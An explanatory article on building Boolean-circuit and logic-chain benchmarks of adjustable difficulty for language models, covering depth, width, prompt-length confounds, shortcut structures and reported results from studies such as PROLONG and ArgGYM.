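# Circuit benchmarks with adjustable difficulty for language models

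## What a circuit benchmark is and why its difficulty is adjustable

A circuit benchmark tests whether a language model can work out the output of a network of logic gates from a description of the network and a set of true or false inputs. Each gate follows a simple rule, such as "true if both inputs are true", but the model has to apply many such rules in the right order without losing track. A program called the generator creates the networks at random and computes the correct answers, so a tester can have new questions for every run and make them as large as needed to challenge the model.

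### Fixed question sets wear out

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, which can become too easy as models improve. BIG-Bench Hard is an example. Its compilers selected 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection, on which no language model of the time beat the average human rater, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In one task, the model has to decide whether each of 250 Boolean expressions, such as "(not True) or False", is true or false. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on the whole set, and developers had largely stopped reporting it. A benchmark is saturated when all strong models score this high, because their scores are then too close to distinguish them.

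Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that drew on similar skills. They set the difficulty by hand, running two Google models on every draft task and revising it until both scored below 70%. The best model they then tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, answered 54.2% of all the questions correctly. (Their headline figure for the same model is 44.8%, a harmonic mean over tasks, which punishes a model for its worst ones. Only the 54.2% compares with the scores below.)

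Models then improved on the same questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 74.4% for a 31-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, up from 19.3% for the previous Gemma of about that size. The strongest models probably score higher, since this one placed 43rd in a June 2026 ranking by human raters reproduced in the same report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the pattern as general, with models saturating evaluations in months when those evaluations were meant to last for years.

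Models score near the maximum on some new benchmarks from the start. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems that people find easy, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Differences between models showed up only when a model had to succeed on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. The average for those five then fell to 85.8%.

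Replacing the benchmark again would mean designing another 23 tasks and tuning each by hand, and a published list can also leak into the training data of later models. With a generator, the tester can adjust the difficulty by changing a number and running the program again.

### Gates, circuits and a worked example

A gate takes one or two true/false values and produces one. An AND gate gives true when both inputs are true, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate when exactly one is. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops, so no gate's output leads back to its own input.

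The circuit below has six gates and four inputs. Inputs A and C are true, and B and D are false.

| Gate | Rule | With these inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | A AND B | true AND false | false |
| g2 | B OR C | false OR true | true |
| g3 | g1 XOR g2 | false XOR true | true |
| g4 | NOT g3 | NOT true | false |
| g5 | g3 AND D | true AND false | false |
| g6 | g4 OR g5 | false OR false | false |

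The output is the value of g6, so the answer is "false". An instance, or question, is one circuit with one set of input values. Changing B to true gives a different instance of the same circuit, and its answer is "true".

The size of a circuit is its total number of gates, here 6. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Here the depth is 4, for example along g1, g3, g4 and g6. It is less than the size because neither g1 nor g2 depends on the other, and the same is true of g4 and g5. Width is the number of intermediate values the solver must keep at once, here 2. The solver keeps g1 and g2 until it has computed g3, and can then discard both. It must keep g3 while computing g4, because g5 also needs g3.

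Circuits of similar size can have very different depths. Forty NOT gates in a row have size 40 and depth 40, while 31 two-input gates arranged over 32 inputs like a knockout tournament have a depth of only 5. The tester can therefore choose what kind of difficulty to add as well as how much. *The NCRI domains* describes a related set of questions in which the model gets a starting number and a list of conditional steps (subtract 9 if the number is above 10, otherwise double it, and so on) and reports the final number. Only the number of steps changes between levels, from two or three in the easy questions to six to eight in the hard ones and up to 12 in the hardest.

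To interpret a score, a tester needs to know the chance level, which is the score of the best strategy that ignores the circuit. In the circuit above, the four inputs have 16 possible combinations of values, and 12 of them make g6 true. A model that always answered "true" would therefore score 75% over all 16, so the chance level is 75% rather than the 50% one might expect for a true/false question.

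Real benchmarks have the same gap between blind guessing and the best blind strategy. In *Hob-VL* (2026), a test of logical questions about images, picking at random from the listed candidates would score 16.9% on one type of question, while always answering "B" would score 19.2%. On the true/false questions, always giving the same answer would score 50%, and models with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum scored between 48.5% and 50.6%. Such scores are no evidence that the models used any information in the questions.

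A model can even score worse than guessing. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model of around 7 billion parameters did worse on BIG-Bench Extra Hard than a rule of always giving each task's most common answer. Kazemi and colleagues examined below-chance scores in their own results and found that these came mostly from models that kept generating text without reaching a final answer. Not reaching an answer is a kind of failure, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could follow the logic.

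### Nested expressions and circuits

In the worked example, g3 feeds two gates. In a nested expression, each result feeds only one operation, the one that encloses it. A sample problem in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has three numbered operations. The first is "True or False", the second is "False xor True", and the third joins their results with "and". The solver works from the inside out, gets true for all three, and can drop each result once the enclosing operation has used it.

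Any circuit can be rewritten as a nested expression, but anything that feeds two gates must then appear twice, along with everything beneath it. In the circuit above, g3 has to be written out in full in two places, which turns six gates into nine operations. Now suppose the tester feeds g6 into another block like g4, g5 and g6, with a fresh input in place of D, and keeps going until there are *m* such blocks. The circuit then has 3 + 3*m* gates, while the expression has 6·2^*m* − 3 operations, because each block needs two copies of everything below it. With ten blocks, the circuit has 33 gates and the expression has 6,141 operations.

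So a circuit describes a lot of computation in a short text, and the solver has to store results and find them again later. A solver that recomputes g3 each time it appears will soon have too much work to finish. Much of the most careful experimental work on language models uses nested expressions or simple chains of rules, which require less storage and retrieval, so a good score there may not carry over to circuits with a lot of sharing.

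### How a language model computes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the downloadable model with the 74.4% score, lists a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers, whether the circuit contains two gates or two hundred. A model that must answer "true" or "false" immediately has roughly one forward pass to evaluate the whole circuit. A deep circuit needs many sequential steps, because g3 can't be evaluated before g1 and g2, but the layers provide only a limited number of steps.

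Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Once it has written "g1 = false", it can look that value up later, so a deep circuit becomes a long series of easy steps. The model still has to copy the right values from the right places. Gemma 4, like many current models, has a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off, so the same circuit can serve as two different tests, one with written reasoning and one without.

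### Where these tests came from

*Empower Nested Boolean Logic via Self-Supervised Curriculum Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early circuit benchmark with numbered levels of difficulty. Each problem starts with a statement of fact, followed by a chain of statements that each declare the previous one true or false. The task is to decide whether the last statement is true. In the paper's example, the first statement is "The earth is flat", the second says the first is false, the third says the second is false, and the fourth says the third is true. The last statement is false, because the values run false, true, false, false. This is about the narrowest possible circuit, a single line with a NOT gate wherever a statement says "false", and there is never more than one value to remember.

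The researchers counted only questions whose starting fact the model had judged correctly, so that they would not mistake ignorance of the fact for a logical error. They also used equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score about 50%. DeBERTa-V3-large, which they trained specifically on the task, did well with one added statement, fell to 65.4% with two, and was close to guessing with three. The accuracy of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, fell more gradually and was somewhat higher when it wrote out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues still estimated that the limit for that year's models was about three nested operations.

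That limit no longer holds, and even then it seemed to depend on how the model was trained. When the researchers trained the same DeBERTa model in stages, starting with one added statement and working up to four, it scored 84.3% on chains of five to eight, longer than any it had trained on. It scored 61.9% when trained on the full range of up to four from the start. The study's lasting contribution is its design, in which one number sets the difficulty of the question and a program can compute the answer at any setting.

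*Binary IQ*, an undated essay from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, proposes something similar because its author had found that GPT-4 sometimes said a three-step plan was finished when the log listed only two completed steps. The test would consist of random Boolean expressions written in plain English, such as "If it's raining, Alice wears a raincoat. She isn't wearing one. Is it raining?" The expressions would become more complex until the models failed.

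Lockstep, an evaluation from August 2026, uses actual gate circuits. While building a simulator of the Minivac 601, an educational computer kit from the 1960s, its author noticed that 2025 models did badly at following a logic circuit through several cycles. They had particular trouble with flip-flops, the components that hold a value from one cycle to the next. Flip-flops involve loops, but drawing each cycle as another section of gates produces an ordinary loop-free circuit. By 2026 models had become noticeably better at following circuits. Lockstep's circuits have adjustable parameters, so it takes little effort to produce new ones just hard enough that every current model fails.

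### A level of difficulty instead of a percentage

A score such as 60% means little on its own when the tester can always make harder circuits, because it depends on the mix of depths the tester picks. For example, a model might always be right on circuits up to depth 8 and guess on deeper ones, with a 50% chance of being right. It would score 75% on a set where half the circuits have depth 8 or less, and 95% on a set where nine in ten do. The tester wants to find the greatest depth the model can handle, which is 8 in both cases.

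Researchers who work with ordinary question sets have begun to move in this direction too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives each model an estimated ability with a margin of error instead of a percentage. In mathematics, the estimates are −1.85 ± 0.21 for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 0.32 ± 0.14 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Readers can use these numbers to compare models across years, but they can't picture an ability of 0.32 the way they can picture a circuit of depth 8, which can be drawn.

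Real models usually fail less abruptly than the imaginary one, with accuracy falling from near-perfect to chance over a range of depths. A usable result therefore includes the depth at which accuracy crosses a stated level, the uncertainty in that depth, the width of the circuits, and how much the model was allowed to write. When a later model gets everything right at that depth, the tester sets the generator to produce deeper circuits, and the new result is on the same scale as the old one.

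## Writing the generator and choosing what to make harder

A program that generates circuit questions can be short, but deciding what its settings should control is harder. Circuit depth, circuit size and prompt length tend to rise together, and a tester who doesn't vary them separately won't know which one made the model fail.

### Building one question

The program can follow these steps:

1. Set the seed and the parameters. The seed is the number that starts the program's random choices, so the same seed and parameters always produce the same question.
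2. Draw the inputs. Create the input wires and make each one true or false at random.
3. Add the gates one at a time. Pick each gate's type from the allowed list, then pick the wires it reads from those that already exist. No loop can arise, because a gate never reads anything that comes after it.
4. Choose the output, which can be the last gate or any gate at the wanted depth.
5. Compute the answer by working through the gates in the order the program made them.
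6. Print the circuit as text, with the input values and the question.
7. Log the seed, every parameter, the program's version and the answer.

In the third step, a program that picks evenly from all earlier wires will make shallow circuits, because doubling the number of gates adds only a few levels at any size. To reach a given depth, the program can sort the wires into levels, with the inputs at level 0, and make every gate read at least one wire from the level just below its own, so that a gate at level 12 has a depth of exactly 12.

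Forcing random expressions to meet a minimum depth can cause the opposite problem, making them deep but very narrow. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026), a collection of generators for reasoning problems, calls these expressions "spikes". Its "bushiness" setting makes the structure spread sideways as it grows.

The fifth step is easy. As *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes, one can number the gates of any loop-free circuit so that each comes after the gates it reads, then evaluate the circuit efficiently in that order. The generator can still contain bugs. In *Agreement Rather than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) used three families of generated tasks, one of them circuits. Another family asked whether a count is odd or even, and in an early version every narrow question had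 the same correct answer. The team now checks each question with separately written code and discards any that fails.

For *ArgGYM*, a benchmark about arguments that can defeat one another, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) recomputed the answers with a second engine that other researchers had written. The two engines agreed on every claim's status in 11,400 evaluations. The *ArgGYM* generator also rejects candidates that lack the structure a level calls for, and it logs accepted seeds and rejection statistics. Rejections are worth logging for circuits too, because a generator that discards most of its candidates may be left with an unusual kind of circuit.

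### What each setting adds

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) notes that a circuit's depth sets the minimum number of sequential steps and its width sets the minimum memory. Size is the total amount of work, and usually also determines the length of the prompt.

The tester can't change size, depth or width alone. In a circuit with the same number of gates in every level, size is depth times width, so 60 gates can form 15 levels of 4 gates or 5 levels of 12. Viakhirev and colleagues dealt with this by generating at least 100 questions for each combination of depth and width. They also made half the answers in each combination true, which keeps chance accuracy at 50%.

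Two circuits with the same depth and size can differ in difficulty because gate types affect how much of the circuit a solver has to work through. If one input of an AND gate is false, the gate gives false whatever the other input is, so the solver may be able to skip everything that leads to that other input. An XOR gate always needs both inputs. A NOT gate adds a level of depth but very little work.

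*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) varied the operators, length and nesting of Boolean expressions separately. The expressions were one to nine words long, with nesting depths from 0 to 6. Depth here counts nested parentheses, so "(not (True))" has depth 2 although it contains only one operation. Depths from different benchmarks are comparable only if the benchmarks define depth the same way.

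Reuse is the number of gates that read the same value. Increasing it means the solver has to store values and look them up later, which nested expressions mostly avoid. Irrelevant gates, which the output doesn't depend on, make the prompt longer without adding to the logic needed for the answer. A solver that works backwards from the output never needs to evaluate them, while one that starts at the inputs may evaluate them all.

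Random gate labels hide the order of evaluation, which labels such as g1, g2 and g3 reveal. The notation can also add a reading task. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns random circuits of AND, OR, XOR and NOT gates into short stories. Each wire becomes a randomly chosen character or object, so that the model can't use what it already knows about the world. The questions need 3 to 10 reasoning steps, and the program writes a worked solution for each. A model that fails on such a story may have misread a sentence, which is much less likely with a line such as "g3 = g1 XOR g2".

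### Listing the gates out of order

Here is the six-gate circuit from the previous section in its original order, and then with new names and the lines shuffled.

| Line | In order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1 = A AND B | p = w OR k |
| 2 | g2 = B OR C | r = t XOR m |
| 3 | g3 = g1 XOR g2 | k = r AND D |
| 4 | g4 = NOT g3 | t = A AND B |
| 5 | g5 = g3 AND D | w = NOT r |
| 6 | g6 = g4 OR g5 | m = B OR C |

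A person can evaluate the ordered list by reading its six lines once. On a first pass through the shuffled list, they can work out only t and m. A second pass through the other four lines gives r, k and w, and a third gives p. That makes eleven line readings instead of six, although the gates and the answer are the same. The number of extra readings grows quickly with depth. For 40 NOT gates in a row, listed backwards, this method takes 820 readings instead of 40.

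A language model can look back at any earlier line without rereading the rest, so it doesn't have this exact problem, but it still has to pick out the right line from many similar ones at every step. Most models also process text from left to right, so when they reach the first shuffled line, they have no information about w or k. With the ordered list, a model could in principle compute each value as it reads. Shuffling should therefore reduce accuracy more when the model has to answer at once than when it can write out its reasoning and go through the gates in its own order.

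### Depth and prompt length

Each extra level of depth adds at least one gate, and therefore at least one line of text. If each gate depends on two others, which each depend on two more, the number of lines roughly doubles with every level. A model may therefore fail on deep questions because the prompts are long.

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) ran into this problem and then measured it in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Their benchmark, PROLONG, came out in October 2026 and uses the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules, and the user asks whether a statement follows from them.

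In one of their examples, an employee may access a system if she has approval for it and has completed training. Approval requires that the system is on the authorised list and someone has verified the employee. Verification requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. The facts are that Alice has completed training, her identity is confirmed, and the payroll and HR systems are authorised. Whether Alice may access the HR system is a question of depth 4, because the longest line of reasoning uses four rules.

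In circuit terms, each rule is an AND gate and each fact is a true input. PROLONG has no negation and only one rule for each conclusion, so one missing fact in the proof makes the statement unprovable.

The generator starts from the statement to prove and works downwards. It gives each rule a random number of conditions, usually about two. At least one condition gets a proof of the full remaining depth, and the others get proofs of random depth up to that. For the unprovable version, it copies the facts for a different set of objects and changes one so that the proof fails. It then shuffles all the rules and facts. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable question, for a total of 2,400 questions. The typical program has 3 rules at depth 2, 95 at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22. The typical prompt grows from 133 tokens at depth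 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest programs in about half a second.

The researchers tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All of them were nearly perfect at the shallowest depths, and most were close to chance (50%) beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22.

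The failures were systematic. As the programs grew, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered "unprovable" more and more often, and by depths 16 to 18 gave that answer to the great majority of questions. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. The two Qwen3.5 models mostly failed by running out of tokens before they reached an answer, even at depth 10.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers at depth 22 show how this bias leads to a score near 50%. It wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its accuracy was at most 47%. A tester who saw only that figure might conclude the model had no preference between the two answers.

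Even when the models correctly rejected a statement, their reasoning often didn't identify the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements at depth 22, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In another 21 it cited provable facts as missing, and in the remaining 29 the explanation was vague or absent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning identified the missing fact in only 11% of its correct rejections. GPT-5.5 classified these explanations, and the researchers checked a tenth of its classifications by hand. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable statement, it typically began the proof correctly and then reported a fact as missing when it was in the program.

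The models may also have stopped too soon. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, though their limit was 64,000. At depth 22 that is about eight tokens per rule, too few to write out the whole proof.

To find out how much of the decline came from prompt length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted whether an answer was correct from the question's depth and the logarithm of the prompt's length, with a separate baseline for each model. For the four open models they later retested, the coefficient was −1.48 for length and −0.15 for depth (not statistically significant, p = 0.108). Depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, so the regression could barely separate their effects, and the small coefficient for depth doesn't show that depth hardly mattered.

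They therefore built a second set in which the prompt stayed the same while the depth changed. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different points in each one. In the access example, this would mean keeping the same facts and rules but asking whether Alice has had a background check, which has depth 1. Each program had one provable and one unprovable question at each of the depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for 600 questions in all. The table gives the average accuracy of the four open models on both sets.

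| Depth | Accuracy, original set | Median tokens, original set | Accuracy, shared programs (median 2,604 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 only asks whether a fact is in the program. Models scored about 14 points lower when that fact was in a long program, and their scores fell another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10 in programs of the same length. Together these drops account for the 29-point fall in the original set. In the new regression, the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both with p < 0.001. Each is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer for an increase of one standard deviation, which cut the odds by about 42% for length and 30% for depth. These coefficients aren't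 directly comparable with the earlier ones, because prompt lengths varied much less in the second set.

The shared programs still don't isolate depth completely. A statement at depth 2 depends on a handful of rules and one at depth 10 on dozens, so the deeper questions also have larger proofs. The 17-point drop combines the effects of depth and proof size. PROLONG also shuffles every program, so its results include the effect of searching but don't separate it out.

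### Nested expressions

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, separates length from depth by varying both. It uses nested expressions of AND, OR and NOT. Length is the number of operators, and depth is the number of nested levels, so one example has a length of five and a depth of 3. The expressions are in postfix notation, which puts each operator after the values it applies to, so a solver can evaluate them from left to right without searching.

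He trained small GPT-2 models on expressions with at most five operators, then tested them on longer and deeper ones. The models had to answer immediately. Among expressions of the same length, accuracy fell quickly towards 50% as depth increased, and the average correlation between depth and accuracy was −0.92. Among expressions of the same depth, accuracy dropped just beyond the training length and then fluctuated, and the average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.21.

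A correlation measures how steadily accuracy falls, not how far it falls. These correlations also cover a small range of lengths, with expressions of at most 14 operators. PROLONG's prompts range from about a hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so it isn't surprising that length mattered more there.

According to He, each layer of the model can resolve only one level of nesting, so a model with few layers must fail on deep expressions. Some of the evidence supports this. In deeper expressions, the correct answer first appeared in later layers, and adding an operator without adding depth made almost no difference. But the accuracy of models with four and eight layers never differed by more than one point at any depth from 5 to 10. If layers were the main limit, the larger models should have coped with deeper expressions. The training set, which contained only shallow expressions, is at least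 as likely a cause.

*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tested general-purpose language models and small models trained for the task. The general-purpose models had trouble with deeply nested expressions, even after further training and even when they could write out and review their reasoning. Small mistakes at one level carried through to the final answer. Among the models trained for the task, only the larger ones with a lot of training data did somewhat better than expected on depths they hadn't seen.

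Both papers found that models did better when a program broke the expression into small parts. In He's version, one model finds the parts that are ready to evaluate, another replaces each with its value, and the process repeats. This gave 66.7% accuracy at depth 12, compared with 51.8% for a model that answered in one step. Individual operations are evidently easier for these models than keeping track of their position in a deeply nested expression.

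### When a higher level is not harder

A single level that combines several settings may not be a reliable measure of difficulty. ArgGYM has fifteen levels, which add longer chains of support, more attacking and defending arguments, and more distracting material. Deveci and colleagues describe the levels as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty", and their results support this caution.

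Scores fell at higher levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, solved 88.1% of the problems in levels 1 to 5 and 76.5% in levels 11 to 15. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 45.2% to 16.0%. But once the researchers controlled for the structural properties of each problem, the level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. In the task of deciding which claims stand, errors were more common with long derivations and with claims whose correct status was "undecided". The number of claims in the question didn't seem to matter, so adding more would probably not have made the problem harder.

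A change can even make a problem easier for one model and harder for another. ArgGYM contains pairs of problems with the same starting position and goal, but one version allows an extra type of move, which makes the shortest known solution one or two steps shorter. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 20.8% to 44.2% when it could use the move, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. This may be partly because ArgGYM rejects any solution more than twice as long as the shortest known one, so the version with the extra move also has a stricter length limit.

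Training can also cancel out the effect of structure. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve their circuit stories using compressed reasoning steps. With one of the methods they compared, the model scored 68.6% on three-step stories and 70.6% on ten-step ones. Its training set had about four times as many ten-step stories as three-step ones.

Reasoning Core gives each generator a single difficulty setting, which can take any value, including fractions. The setting controls several features at once, such as the number of variables and the depth of the proof. When a feature has to be a whole number, the program rounds at random, so 3.4 becomes 3 in 60% of cases and 4 in the rest. This lets the average difficulty rise smoothly. Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 200 problems per task at setting 0 and another 200 at setting 5. GPT-5 failed more often at the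 harder setting on "most tasks", but not all.

A single difficulty setting that changes everything at once is convenient for training, where the aim is to give the model slightly harder problems as it improves. It is less useful for measurement, because if a model begins to fail at setting 3.4, the tester doesn't know whether the cause was depth, the number of variables or something else. The same number can also mean different things in different tasks.

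### A benchmark with one setting that varies

The following design changes only the depth of the question. It borrows the idea of shared programs from PROLONG. Every circuit has 32 levels of four gates, and the tester asks for the value of a gate at a chosen level.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Depth | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32 |
| Size | 128 gates in every prompt |
| Width | Four values pass from each level to the next |
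| Gate types | Three XOR gates and one NOT gate in each level |
| Reuse | Two gates read each value, except for one value per level that has a single reader |
| Listing order | Shuffled, with the same listing for all eight questions about a circuit |
| Irrelevant gates | All the gates that the chosen gate doesn't depend on |
| Names and notation | Random two-letter names, one gate per line |
| Inputs | Four, each true or false at random |
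| Questions | 200 circuits with one question at each depth, 1,600 in all |

To build a level, the program takes the four values from the level below in random order and calls them *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The new gates are *a* XOR *b*, *b* XOR *c*, *c* XOR *d* and NOT *d*. One can always work back from the four results to the original values, starting with *d*. So if a model gets one value wrong, at least one value will be wrong in every later level, up to the level in the question. With AND and OR gates, an early mistake would often disappear, because a false input to an AND gate hides an error in the other input. A model could then guess the values in the early levels and still be right more often than chance. This choice of gates removes that shortcut, but ruling out others takes further checks. Each gate is also true for exactly half of the 16 possible inputs, so the chance level should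 be about 50% at every depth.

The drawback is that the benchmark doesn't test AND or OR. As in PROLONG, something besides depth also still varies. The number of gates the answer depends on rises from about 9 at depth 4 to about 120 at depth 32, which is unavoidable when the width stays the same. To see how much this matters, the tester can build a second set with eight gates per level and half as many levels. If models fail at the same depth in both sets, the likely cause is the number of consecutive steps. If they fail after about the same number of gates, the cause is more likely the total amount of work. Running the original circuits again with the gates in order would measure how much difficulty searching adds.

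## Removing shortcuts that avoid the computation

The six-gate circuit from the first section has depth 4, but for half of its inputs a solver can ignore most of it. When D is true, g5 has the same value as g3 and g4 has the opposite value, so either g4 or g5 is true, and g6 is true whatever A, B and C are. The circuit's size and depth don't reflect this shortcut. Random generators produce many such cases, and some kinds of circuit consist almost entirely of them.

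### Deep circuits with easy answers

The simplest deep circuit is a chain, in which each gate takes the previous gate's result and one new input. A chain of depth *d* has *d* + 1 inputs. In the examples that follow, each input is true or false with equal probability.

In a chain of AND gates, the output is true only if every input is true. A chain of depth 5 has six inputs, and 63 of their 64 possible combinations give false. A model that always answers "false" therefore scores 98.4%. At depth 10 it scores 99.95%, so adding depth makes the test easier.

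Choosing AND or OR at random for each gate makes true and false equally common overall, but it leaves another shortcut. A false input to an AND gate settles its result, and so does a true input to an OR gate. The newest input therefore settles each gate half the time. A solver can start at the output and work backwards until it finds a settled gate. It always reads the last gate, and it reads the one before with probability 1/2, the one before that with probability 1/4, and so on, so it reads at most 2 gates on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), however deep the chain is. If it stops after five gates and guesses when none of them is settled, it is right 63 times in 64. Even a solver that looks only at the type of the last gate, answering "false" for AND and "true" for OR, is right 75% of the time.

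A chain of XOR gates gives balanced answers, and every input matters because changing any one of them changes the output. But the output is true exactly when an odd number of inputs are true, so a solver can count the true inputs and ignore how the gates are wired. It can also combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one value is left. A chain with 32 inputs and a depth of 31 then needs only five rounds.

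Mixing all the gate types in one chain doesn't solve the problem either. Once the solver knows a gate's new input, that gate can only keep the value passing along the chain, reverse it, set it to true or set it to false. Here is a chain of seven gates that starts with the value true.

| Gate | Operation | Effect | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | XOR true | reverse | false |
| 2 | AND false | set to false | false |
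| 3 | OR false | keep | false |
| 4 | NOT | reverse | true |
| 5 | XOR true | reverse | false |
| 6 | AND true | keep | false |
| 7 | NOT | reverse | true |

A solver can get the answer without following the chain by finding the last gate that set the value and counting the reversals after it. Here, gate 2 set the value to false, and the three reversals after it make it true because three is odd. If AND, OR and XOR are equally common, a third of the gates set the value, and the last of these is on average about three gates from the end. Using more XOR gates moves that gate further from the end, but then most of the work is counting reversals.

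This method works for any circuit that carries a single value forward, so adding depth without width does not prevent it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves more generally that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can replace the steps of a large class of step-by-step processes with counters and memory units. The number of layers needed depends on how many states the process can be in, not on how many steps it has. The memory units are flip-flops, and *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that several together can represent more complex functions.

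Adding a second running value doesn't remove this kind of shortcut, because two bits have only four states, and every process with four states allows it. A process that rearranges five objects avoids the shortcut, but tracking one of those objects takes three bits, so the circuit needs a width of at least three.

One way to save steps still works at any width, and trained models use it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the final order of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models learned to merge neighbouring rearrangements, doubling the stretch covered with each layer. Some models first ruled out some of the possible orders by checking whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. These models were less reliable on long series. The researchers found no evidence that any of the models followed the rearrangements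 one at a time.

Merging two levels of a wide circuit takes a lot of computation, because the solver has to work out what the pair does to every possible combination of values. There are 16 combinations at width 4 and 65,536 at width 16. Circuits made only of XOR and NOT gates are an exception. Each gate's value is the XOR of some of the circuit's inputs, possibly reversed, so the solver only has to track which inputs those are and whether the result is reversed. The 32-level benchmark at the end of the previous section uses only these gates, so a solver could merge its levels in five rounds.

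### How often a changed input changes the output

One way to find circuits that ignore their inputs is to flip an input and see whether the output changes. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) defines the influence of an input as the probability that flipping it changes the output, and average sensitivity as the sum of all the inputs' influences. The XOR of three inputs has an average sensitivity of 3, because flipping any input always changes the output.

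In an AND chain of depth 20, flipping one of the 21 inputs changes the output only if the other 20 are all true, which happens about one time in a million. In an XOR chain, it always does. In a chain of random AND and OR gates, flipping the newest input changes the output half the time, because the previous gate's result may already have settled the answer. Each step further back halves the probability. These probabilities add up to 1 at every depth, so flipping a randomly chosen input of a depth-20 chain changes the output about 1 time in 21, or 4.8%.

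Suppose a circuit has many gates in each layer, a fraction *p* of the values in one layer have changed, and each gate in the next layer reads two values from that layer at random. The probability that exactly one of a gate's inputs has changed is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the probability that both have changed is *p*².

An AND or OR gate passes on a single change half the time, when its other input doesn't settle the result. If both inputs change, the result changes only if the inputs were equal before, which is also half the time. If a fraction *p* of the values in one layer have changed, the fraction in the next layer is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²/2, or *p* − *p*²/2, which is always smaller than *p*. An XOR gate always passes on a single change, but two changes cancel out, so the next fraction is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which rises towards one half over successive layers. The table shows the probability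 that a gate's value has changed after one of eight inputs was flipped.

| Layers | AND and OR | Half XOR, half AND and OR | XOR only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 34.5% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 39.8% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The calculation assumes that each gate's input values are independent, so it is only approximate for narrow circuits. Still, it shows why a generator that uses only AND and OR gates produces deep circuits whose outputs barely depend on their inputs. Making half the gates XOR largely fixes this.

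*Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) studied which functions random layered circuits compute as they become very deep. With only AND gates or only OR gates, the circuits all compute the same function. With majority gates, which output the value most of their inputs have, every possible function becomes equally likely, provided the first layer can also read negated inputs and constants. Majority gates are balanced, meaning they output true and false equally often, and they are not built from XOR alone. XOR gates are also balanced, but circuits of XOR and NOT gates on four inputs can compute only 32 of the 65,536 possible functions, and two of those are constant.

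### Stated depth and required depth

Published reasoning datasets have the same problem. Their generators usually build a proof of a chosen length and give the model the proof's starting statements, but the model may find a shorter proof. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) audited eight datasets for mandatory steps, the steps that appear in every possible proof.

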